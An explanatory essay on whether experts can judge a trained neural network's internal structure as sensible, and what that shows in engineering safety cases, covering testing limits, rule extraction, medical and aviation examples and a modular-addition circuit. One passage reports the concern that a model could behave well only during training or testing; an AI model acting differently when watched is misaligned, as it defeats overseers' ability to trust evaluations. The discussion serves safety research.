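# Can experts judge whether the inside of a trained neural network makes sense, and what would that show about safety?

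## Why look inside a network instead of only testing it?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Networks read medical scans, find pedestrians in a car's camera images and, as large language models, write text and software. Anyone who wants to rely on a network where mistakes are dangerous needs reason to believe it is safe. They can test its behaviour by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. They can also examine its internal structure, meaning what the network represents between input and output and how it uses those representations.

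If someone could make a network's internal structure visible, a person who knows the task might be able to judge whether it makes sense. It does if the network relies on the quantities and steps the task calls for, and not on ones the task rules out. A radiologist would presumably approve of a network that reads scans by the shape of a lesion, and reject one that relies on the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. The question is whether such approval can support a claim that the network is safe.

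### A network small enough to read

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a way of training networks that became standard. One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. It is a network that detects whether a row of six on/off inputs reads the same in both directions. It has six input units, two "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and a constant of its own (the bias), and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, called its activation. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

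An online reproduction of the experiment, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, lists the weights from one run. The weights into the first hidden unit are −1.90, 3.79, −7.55, 7.55, −3.79 and 1.90, and each input counts as +1 when on and −1 when off. Weights at mirror-image positions are equal and opposite, so any symmetrical row gives a total of exactly zero. For the row on-off-on-on-off-on, the six products are −1.90, −3.79, −7.55, 7.55, 3.79 and 1.90, which add up to zero. If the third input is switched off, the total becomes 15.10. The second hidden unit has almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so it detects the mismatches that give the first a negative total. A negative bias keeps both units inactive when the total is zero, and the output unit turns on only when both are inactive.

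The sizes of the weights matter too. They are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no combination of mismatches can add up to zero. With a ratio of 1:2:3, mismatches in all three pairs could cancel out, and the network would classify some asymmetrical rows as symmetrical.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to some property of the input. Here each hidden unit supplies one feature by responding to a mismatch between the two halves in a particular direction. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out one step of the computation. This whole network is a single circuit, but larger networks have many. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces one in an image-recognition network, where a unit that responds to cars draws on earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. This is a sensible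 way to detect a car. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, and another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone examining a large network therefore cannot assume that each unit has only one meaning.

Nobody chose the ratio 1:2:4. The researchers chose the number of units, supplied all 64 possible rows with the right answers, and started from small random weights. The training procedure then adjusted the weights a little at a time to reduce the error, over 1,425 passes through the examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people generally specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Training does not always produce this ratio. Of 30 training runs in the online reproduction, 20 solved the task, 17 of them with the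 1:2:4 pattern and three with somewhat different proportions. Four others got stuck answering "not symmetrical" every time, which is right for 56 of the 64 rows (87.5%).

Training produces a list of numbers, called weights, and a score, but no design document for a reviewer to check them against. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights in place of the machine instructions.

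Nobody needs to look inside the symmetry network to check it, because it has only 64 possible inputs and we can test them all. But a version with 40 input units would have more than a trillion possible inputs. Looking inside is attractive in that case because, if the weights followed the same pattern, the argument from the weights would still cover every input.

### How far testing goes

In industries where failures kill people, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case, a main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. For a network that reads medical scans, the main claim might be that it misses no more than one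 tumour in 10,000 at a given group of hospitals. Evidence for that claim could include test results, which come from outside the network, and a finding from inside it that it relies on the appearance of tissue.

The rarer a failure is, the more tests it takes to show that a network's failure rate is that low. If a network fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3/*p* tests (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up). A claim of one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, and a claim of one in a billion needs three billion. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7/*p*. If the developer retrains the network because of that failure, the weights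 change, and the earlier results no longer describe the current network.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. To show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to that of human drivers in the United States, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash (quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). They concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required.

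Commercial aircraft face a stricter standard, roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if a tester starts with no other information and sees a system run for some number of hours without failure, the odds that it will run that long again without failure are only even. To get even odds for the next billion hours, the tester needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put at about 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

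A few tests tell engineers more about a physical structure than about software, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold nine. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) stresses that software is different, since passing tests doesn't show that it will work in the cases between those tested.

All of these calculations also assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and they knew of no way to work out its reliability in one environment from a figure measured in another. Testing a network on three billion scans from one hospital's machines would not show how it handles scans from another hospital's machines. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the tests must be marked correctly and that the future must resemble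 the past.

Many uses don't require a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Testing 3,000 well-chosen cases is enough to support a claim of one failure in a thousand, so looking inside the network adds less. The more harm a failure would cause, the more we need evidence beyond testing.

### What reviewers of ordinary software do

Aircraft software gets certified without 115,000 years of testing, so the rest of the confidence in it has to come from what people know about the system before the tests begin. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before starting.

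Engineers justify that belief by examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers define the environment the system will work in, write down what it must do there, look for hazards, and turn the hazards into safety requirements. After that, they specify how the system will work and check that the finished program meets both the specification and the safety requirements. They do this mainly through code review, in which people read the program line by line, along with testing and static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it. They use very little mathematical proof. These methods are slow, expensive and fairly elementary, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at this step.

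This is the best precedent for trusting people who look inside a machine, but it applies only partly to neural networks. Code reviewers read text that other people wrote to be read and compare it with a specification, and a trained network has neither. Aircraft accidents also show a limit of code review. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to the steps before coding, where engineers work out what the system must do and what could go wrong. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, its designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A reviewer could have confirmed that the code matched its requirements and still missed this mistake, because it was in the requirements themselves, and catching it takes knowledge of flying.

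### Guard the network, or vouch for it

In the June 2025 revision of their report on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby used this tradition to argue against relying on neural networks at all where the stakes are high. A strong safety claim needs good reasons to believe that failures will stay below some very low rate. Testing cannot supply those reasons, and analysis can do so only when engineers understand the internal design well enough to show that it behaves properly in all circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, which arrives at an opaque internal design by trial and error over a limited set of examples. They acknowledge recent progress in linking learned concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but judge it still some way from what assurance requires.

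Their remedy is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check by established methods. For example, a network may fly an unmanned aircraft as long as a conventional navigation system monitors the aircraft's position and takes over if it leaves an agreed block of airspace. The safety claim then depends on the navigation system. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) described the choice as between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and firmly favoured the first.

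A guard often needs to perceive the world, and for many tasks only machine learning does this well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensor systems classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. Checking the car's planned path against that picture of the road would not have helped, because the picture was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such cases require some trust in the learned parts. A general-purpose language model raises a similar problem, because it is hard to write down what a correct answer would be, let alone build a simple device that checks for it.

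The opposing approach, also found in some early safety criteria for neural networks, is to seek assurance of the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective and include in it careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. The case for including inspection is clearest when a network's behaviour could be misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards, such as training on human feedback and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust against a model that behaves well only during training or testing. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model. Evidence from inside it might, though Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods are good enough.

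The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both would count a thorough understanding of a network's internal structure in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby deny that anyone can get that understanding, but this is a claim about the state of a young science and could turn out to be false, perhaps only for small networks. They also describe the two positions as ends of a spectrum, depending on how much a safety case relies on the network itself. Someone who wants to put a scan reader into a hospital has to choose how much to rely on it. They can treat the network as an untrusted part and leave safety to a second reader and alarms, or they can rely on it to some extent because experts have looked inside and approved. The second option is worth choosing only if the experts' approval is good evidence that the network is safe.

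### Who the experts are

The National Research Council asked for expertise in both software and the domain where the software will work. For ordinary programs, the two are fairly easy to combine. With a programmer's help, a flight-control engineer can follow a line of code that compares airspeed with a limit. Combining them is harder for a neural network. A domain expert, such as a radiologist or flight-control engineer, knows the task, while an interpretability researcher knows the network and has the tools to find features and circuits in it.

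In another of the 1986 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who is whose aunt. It got the other four right. Each person had their own input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's generation or branch of the family. The researchers drew the weights from the 24 people to the first hidden units as black and white rectangles and looked for patterns. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked their branch of the family. People who could read the weights found these patterns, but judging them takes someone who knows how families work and can confirm that generation and branch are what one needs to tell an aunt from a cousin.

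When a network learns about only a few dozen people in two simple family trees, the same person can extract and name its features and judge whether they make sense. A radiologist can't do both for a network with millions of weights, and sees only the features the researcher has extracted and named. The radiologist is therefore judging the researcher's account of the network, and any mistake in that account carries over into the judgment.

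## What have safety engineers asked inspection to show?

A researcher can describe a network to a domain expert as a list of if-then rules, which look much like the code that software reviewers already read. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed a way to produce such rules for tasks in molecular biology. They argued that it is hard to be confident that a network is reliable if nobody can understand its decisions. Their paper was not about safety, but safety engineers later took up this argument.

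### Turning a network into rules

One of Towell and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start the reading of a gene. They began with rules from the biological literature. These rules classify a sequence as a promoter if it has the right letters in two binding regions, roughly 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and the right letters elsewhere to give the DNA helix a suitable twist, a condition called conformation. The rules were far too strict, rejecting all 53 promoters in the test as well as the 53 other sequences.

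Towell and Shavlik then built a network whose units and strong connections copied the rules. They added weak connections so that the network could learn anything the rules lacked, and trained it on examples. They then had about 3,000 connections to turn back into rules.

The obvious way to write a unit as rules is to list the combinations of inputs whose weights add up to more than its threshold, the total above which it turns on. For the promoter network this gave 322 rules, too many to make sense of. Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". It has six steps:

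1. Group the connections into each unit that have similar weights.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete any group that cannot change whether the unit turns on, or that never made a difference on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which units turn on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
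6. Simplify the rule into a plain count where possible.

In their worked example, a unit has four connections with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One strong connection and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong ones add up to 12.2. The weak connections therefore never affect whether the unit turns on, which happens whenever at least two of the three strong connections are active.

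On sequences the network had not seen in training, the rules were about as accurate as the network. The same was true on a second task, finding the boundaries where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene's message. Towell and Shavlik also found that the rules and the network gave the same answer on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the boundary training examples. But where the network was wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries.

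This is a serious problem for a safety reviewer, who most needs to see the network's mistakes. A biologist who approved these rules would be approving a better program than the network. The percentages probably rest on few cases, since the network made few mistakes on its training examples, but Towell and Shavlik's explanation makes the result believable. Weak connections pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and the method deletes them. In other tests, on artificial problems with known answers, the extracted rules were sometimes completely correct when the network was not, and the network's errors came from weak connections that the rules had left out.

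One could install the rules instead of the network. That would not have reduced accuracy here, but it only works where a short list of rules can perform the task.

The new rules kept most of the letters in the original rules but no longer required all of them. One rule for a binding region needs only three letters out of five. The new rules also dropped conformation entirely. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the biological literature overstated the importance of conformation, partly because other learning methods had also dropped it or made little use of it. A biologist checking the network against the literature might instead have marked the omission as a fault. A mismatch between a network and expert opinion does not by itself show which is wrong.

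Towell and Shavlik counted the rules and conditions and relied on their own reading of the rules, without testing whether biologists could judge them. They found the rules "somewhat murky" but far clearer than the network. They could name the network's units only because they had built it from named rules, which a network that starts from random weights does not have. They also had to assume that training left the units' meanings intact, and their checks suggested that it usually did.

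### Rules for a flight controller

Around 2000, NASA and its partners were testing neural networks in the flight control system of a modified F-15. The networks estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. One had fixed weights, while another, called a dynamic cell structure, kept learning in flight so that the system could compensate for failures such as a stuck rudder.

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) provides a checklist for reviewing these networks, with a focus on fixed ones. Reviewers should check the training data, the layout of the network and the rule for stopping training. They should confirm that the weights stay the same when loaded into the aircraft, that outputs stay within valid ranges, and that outputs do not jump unexpectedly between the points in the training data. A pilot should also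 try out the system. The checklist items in the report's summary do not include working out what the parts of the network represent.

In 2004, Darrah, Taylor and Skias tried to add this for the network that learned in flight, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. The network divides the possible flight conditions into cells and assigns each new input to the cell with the nearest centre. For each cell, their program recorded the lowest and highest value of every variable in the training data that fell into it, and turned these ranges into a rule. One rule was that if the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234, and two airflow angles are within similarly narrow limits, then a certain coefficient of the aircraft's pitching motion is between 0.346 and 0.409.

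Darrah and colleagues compared these rules with two project documents, the requirements specification and the description of the interfaces between components. They mainly checked whether the ranges in the rules stayed within those in the specification. For instance, if the network started out with cells centred on zero, some cells might extend to altitudes or speeds outside the flight envelope, and engineers could see this in the rules. Engineers could also compare neighbouring rules to see whether the coefficients changed smoothly between regions. Darrah and colleagues describe faults that engineers could find with these comparisons, but give no example of a fault actually found this way.

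Agreement with the documents is therefore modest evidence, because it shows that the network works within the permitted limits but not that the coefficients are right for the conditions inside them. It also depends on the rules describing the network accurately. On a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers, the rules and the network classified 82% of cases the same way. Darrah and colleagues had not yet settled how to measure accuracy on the flight data. They warned that although each rule describes a box and the real cells have slanted sides, an exact description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the weights. Since the network keeps learning in flight, a set of rules also describes it only at one moment.

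### The function must be correct

Darrah and colleagues had a technique and were looking for uses for it. Kurd and Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, started from the other end, by asking what a safety case for a neural network would have to establish. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that safety-critical industries mostly limited networks to giving advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. They proposed that such an argument should meet four goals:

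- The network has correctly mapped the function it is meant to perform.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs (they considered this optional for some applications).
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Engineers can pursue the last goal from outside the network, for example with a monitor that blocks outputs beyond a set limit. Kurd and Kelly held that the first goal needs more than outside methods. Methods that vary the inputs and watch the outputs, such as sensitivity analysis, leave the network a black box, and in their view cannot provide a satisfactory argument that it has the right function. They distinguished these from methods that work from the individual neurons and weights.

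Their reason is that engineers look for hazards by going through a system's functions one at a time and asking what would happen if each failed or gave a wrong result. A test set gives an overall error rate but does not identify those functions. A British defence standard that Kurd and Kelly cite also called for arguments from analysis as well as testing, and engineers cannot analyse a black box.

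This goal concerns the function the network computes, and a sensible structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. A network could compute the right function in a way no engineer would have chosen. It could also look sensible but compute a slightly wrong function, as the symmetry detector would if its weights were in the ratio 1:2:3. Kurd and Kelly treat inspection as a means of checking the function, so an expert who finds the structure reasonable still has to check that the function is correct.

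Their goal also assumes that someone knows the correct function. That is true for the symmetry detector, but engineers usually train a network because nobody can write the function down, as with a network that reads scans. Kurd and Kelly partly allowed for this by letting a safety case cover only part of the function, provided that engineers can find and deal with the hazards in that part.

### A network built to be readable

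Ordinary networks scatter their function over their weights in a way that Kurd and Kelly called incomprehensible. Their later paper, *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), described a different kind of network, a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN, which represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule for an engine might be "if the turbine is hot and its speed is rising, reduce the fuel". "Hot" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so several rules can apply at once, and the network combines their outputs. Engineers can read the rules directly, without having to extract them. They also derive constraints from a hazard analysis, and the network has to stay within these as it learns.

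The main demonstration was in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005), where a SCANN controlled a simulated jet engine. It could adapt as the engine wore out, an advantage over a conventional controller with fixed settings.

The SCANN's design restricts which intermediate quantities it can learn. Kurd and Kelly had already warned in 2003 that restricting a network enough to make a safety argument about it might limit its performance too much. They reported that the SCANN kept valuable performance characteristics, which is plausible for an engine controller because its inputs are quantities that engineers already have names for, such as temperature and speed. Writing fuzzy rules over the millions of pixels in a scan seems much harder. For such tasks, people most want to use networks that can learn their own intermediate quantities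 without these restrictions.

### Tracing neurons to features

A decade later, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, tried to adapt software certification rules to ordinary neural networks. Existing standards require developers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Cheng and colleagues proposed that network developers instead connect individual neurons to features by stating the conditions under which each neuron becomes active.

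This is a weaker demand than the one it replaces, which was to trace code to a requirement and so explain why the code is there. Tracing a neuron to a feature explains when the neuron responds, but not what the rest of the network does with the response. For example, a neuron that reliably detects a car in the next lane is no use if its output has no effect on later layers.

Cheng and colleagues tested their proposals on networks that suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway, based on 84 inputs such as the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles. They could only partly do the tracing with the tools available, such as deconvolution, which projects a neuron's activity back onto the input to show what the neuron responds to.

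Another part of their proposal worked better. They required that the network never suggest moving left at high speed when there is a vehicle on the left, and translated the network into equations and inequalities. A program then searched all possible inputs for the highest leftward speed the network could suggest in that situation. For five networks of different sizes, trained on the same data, this speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all of the networks met the requirement. For a sixth, larger network, the search for the highest speed ran out of time, but the program proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second.

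Networks trained on the same data can differ in whether they are safe, so an expert's approval of one does not carry over to another. Where engineers can state a requirement as a formula and the network is small enough to verify, a proof is better than an expert's opinion because it covers every input and does not require anyone to understand the network. Expert inspection is most useful for requirements that nobody can write as a formula, such as "diagnose the disease from the signs of the disease".

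### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Researchers at York have used medical examples to work out where explanations belong in a safety case. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable outline that developers can fill in for their own system. Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support this claim, developers argue that they have used the right method of explanation, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting, and that its format suits them. The argument about method must show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the system works. Ward and Habli point out that being faithful is different from satisfying the audience, and that explanations can mislead people even when they closely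 match a network's outputs.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral recommendation. Clinicians also identify the tissues before making a diagnosis, so they can follow the system's overall logic, and they can look at the map for each patient. Ward and Habli conclude that the explanation is faithful by definition, because the logic clinicians see is the system's actual logic.

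That is true of the division into two steps, but, as Ward and Habli acknowledge, nobody has interpreted either of the networks that carry out those steps. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and catch a mistake in the first step. The second network might still base its diagnosis on an irrelevant detail of an accurate map, and the argument would be unchanged. The pattern supports a claim that clinicians understand the system at a certain level, but someone still has to show that this level is deep enough for safety.

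*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) compared what a network relied on with what clinicians know. The network predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. If the breathing tube is removed too early, it may have to be reinserted urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the patient's discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, on hospital records with 25 inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92. Logistic regression, a simpler method that people can read more directly, scored 0.83. They chose the network for its performance and set out to explain it afterwards.

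Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. On average across all the data, the five most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure of each breath and the pressure left in the lungs between breaths. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The researchers compared this ranking with a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators, and consulted clinicians. Three of the top five inputs corresponded to items on the checklist, and there were good clinical reasons for the other two.

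In their safety argument, this result supports one claim, "valid clinical association demonstrated". The overall claim is that the network meets its safety requirement of predicting readiness in a timely way. That claim also rests on separate arguments about the data, the training, the network's measured performance and its robustness. Keeping these arguments separate is sensible, because a network could rely on sedation and oxygen, as a doctor would, and still recommend removing the tube too early. Jia and colleagues say their evidence is not enough to justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be needed.

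The evidence is weaker than it may seem even for the claim about clinical association. About 20 of the 25 inputs are measurements of the patient's condition or ventilator settings, and a clinician could probably explain why any of them matters. If so, a random ranking would put five reasonable inputs at the top about 29% of the time. The inputs also included the result of a spontaneous breathing trial, a standard test of whether a patient can manage without the ventilator. It was not in the top five, and Jia and colleagues do not comment on its absence or say what kind of ranking would have counted against the network.

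An explanation also helped Jia and colleagues decide which patients to train on. They suspected that patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours were teaching the network to remove it too soon, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. They picked a patient whom only the first network wrongly predicted to be ready, and estimated how much each training case had contributed to the error. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients whose tubes had come out too soon or who had otherwise needed them back, and the researchers left this group out of the training data. One patient is weak evidence, but the explanation led to a change in the network as well as a favourable opinion of it.

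Jia and colleagues considered but decided against giving clinicians rules, as Towell and Shavlik had done for biologists. Machine learning is most useful for complex tasks where clinicians have no agreed rules, and clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter. But a ranking of factors contains much less information than rules do. It does not show whether high oxygen counts for or against removing the tube, or how the network combines oxygen with sedation. Experts may find a ranking easier to approve partly because it gives them less to object to.

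### What current guidance asks for

York researchers also developed AMLAS, a general method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The latest journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six stages. Developers define the component's role in the larger system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, and justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument. In verification, developers check that the network meets its safety requirements on inputs not in the training data. The method is mainly for networks with a fixed task, such as recognising road signs, and not for large language models. Jia and colleagues, two of whom helped to write AMLAS, judged in 2022 that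 it set good high-level objectives but gave too little detail on how to meet them, and they presented model explanations as one way to provide that detail.

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes a list of objectives for autonomous systems. The fourth version, SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), occasionally uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guidance can apply across industries. SASWG expects users to explain and justify how they interpret these words. In the previous edition, SASWG (2022) said that the objectives had much stronger support from theory than from practice and were not yet "proven through use".

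Aviation has gone furthest towards binding rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explainability separately from learning assurance, its term for evidence that developers have managed the data, training and testing properly. EASA covered both in the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024, and published a proposed third issue in June 2026. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain aviation's current level of safety. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article.

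In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said explanations should give users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level "fit for the safety and operational context". This list does not include the steps by which a network reaches its outputs. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer putting safeguards around a network to trying to show that the network itself can be trusted.

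The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also issued a first technical specification on the objectives and methods of explaining machine-learning models (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles.

EASA's summary, the introduction to the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives and the outline of AMLAS include no test for whether a network's internal structure is sensible. They do not say who should judge the structure, what the judge should compare it with, or what result should count as a failure. A developer who wants to use experts' approval as evidence has to propose a test and persuade the regulator that it is good.

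## What would a sensible structure look like, and is there only one?

Anyone who proposes a test for sensible structure must first say what would pass it. Calling a structure sensible involves at least five claims, and some can be true of a network while others are false. For each claim, someone who knows the task has to decide what would count as sensible, and someone who knows the network has to find out whether its structure meets that standard.

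| Claim | What the domain expert decides | What the interpretability researcher finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The network depends on the right inputs | Which inputs bear on the answer | Which inputs affect the output |
| It represents the intermediate quantities the task needs | Which quantities those are, and what could replace them | Whether the network contains them and uses them later |
| It combines them by a valid procedure | Whether the procedure, once written out, gives right answers | Whether the network follows that procedure |
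| It respects known symmetries or laws | Which ones hold, and under what conditions | Whether the network ever breaks them |
| It uses nothing the task forbids | What is off limits | Whether the account of what the network uses is complete |

The medical examples above cover only part of this list. Jia and colleagues' ranking of inputs to the ventilator network is relevant to the first claim, and the tissue map in DeepMind's eye-disease system is relevant to the second. Neither shows how the system gets from these quantities to its answer.

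Checking a network for symmetries often doesn't require looking inside it. For example, addition gives the same result in either order, so anyone can swap the inputs to a network that adds and see whether its answer changes. Showing that a network uses nothing improper is much harder. One good experiment can show that a medical network uses a patient's oxygen level, but ruling out every improper cue, including those nobody has thought of, requires a complete account of what the network uses.

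Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) proposes criteria for judging whether transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, use what is found inside them. According to a summary by IAIFI, an AI and physics institute, two of the criteria test for correlation and two test for causation, one weakly and one strongly. By these criteria, small transformers that predicted the motion of a mass on a spring used the matrix exponential, a standard numerical method. The evidence was much weaker when the researchers added friction, and they cautioned against generalising from the frictionless case.

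### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have come closest to checking the whole list with addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Angles give the same answer without subtracting 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees. The full turn leads back to the same place, and the remaining 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

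Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this with 113 in place of 12. They gave their main network 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the right answers, and tested it on the rest, where it eventually got almost everything right. Each number was just a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers found that the network used the following method to add *a* and *b*:

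1. Turn *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and do the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, so consecutive numbers are *k*/113 of a turn apart.
2. Combine the two points into the point for the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
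3. Give every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), and choose the answer with the highest score.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when *c* is the right answer.

With a single circle, the right answer would barely win, scoring 1 against 0.998 for the closest wrong answer. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle tends to score badly on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

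Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They broke these waves down into frequencies, each corresponding to a value of *k*, and found that only five mattered. They then examined the weights that turn the activity of the network's 512 middle units into scores, and found that these almost exactly matched the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. When they used the same weights to read the units' activity, they got the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*), as the method requires. The full formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

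They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. When they deleted the ten patterns of activity that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had rated all answers equally.

This is about as complete as such evidence gets. The network represents a suitable quantity, combines it by a procedure any mathematician can check, and performs slightly better when the rest of its activity is removed. The evidence still has gaps, since 79 of the 512 units did not closely follow a single frequency. As with the symmetry detector, testing every possible input would be enough to check this network.

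The network's training history shows why experts shouldn't approve a structure on sight. The network first memorised the training pairs and did poorly on all others. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the circle method took shape in the weights, but the error on unseen pairs stayed flat. The network started getting those pairs right only later, as training removed the memorised answers. A mathematician who inspected it after 9,000 passes would have found most of a valid method, even though the network still did poorly on unseen pairs.

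### A second valid method

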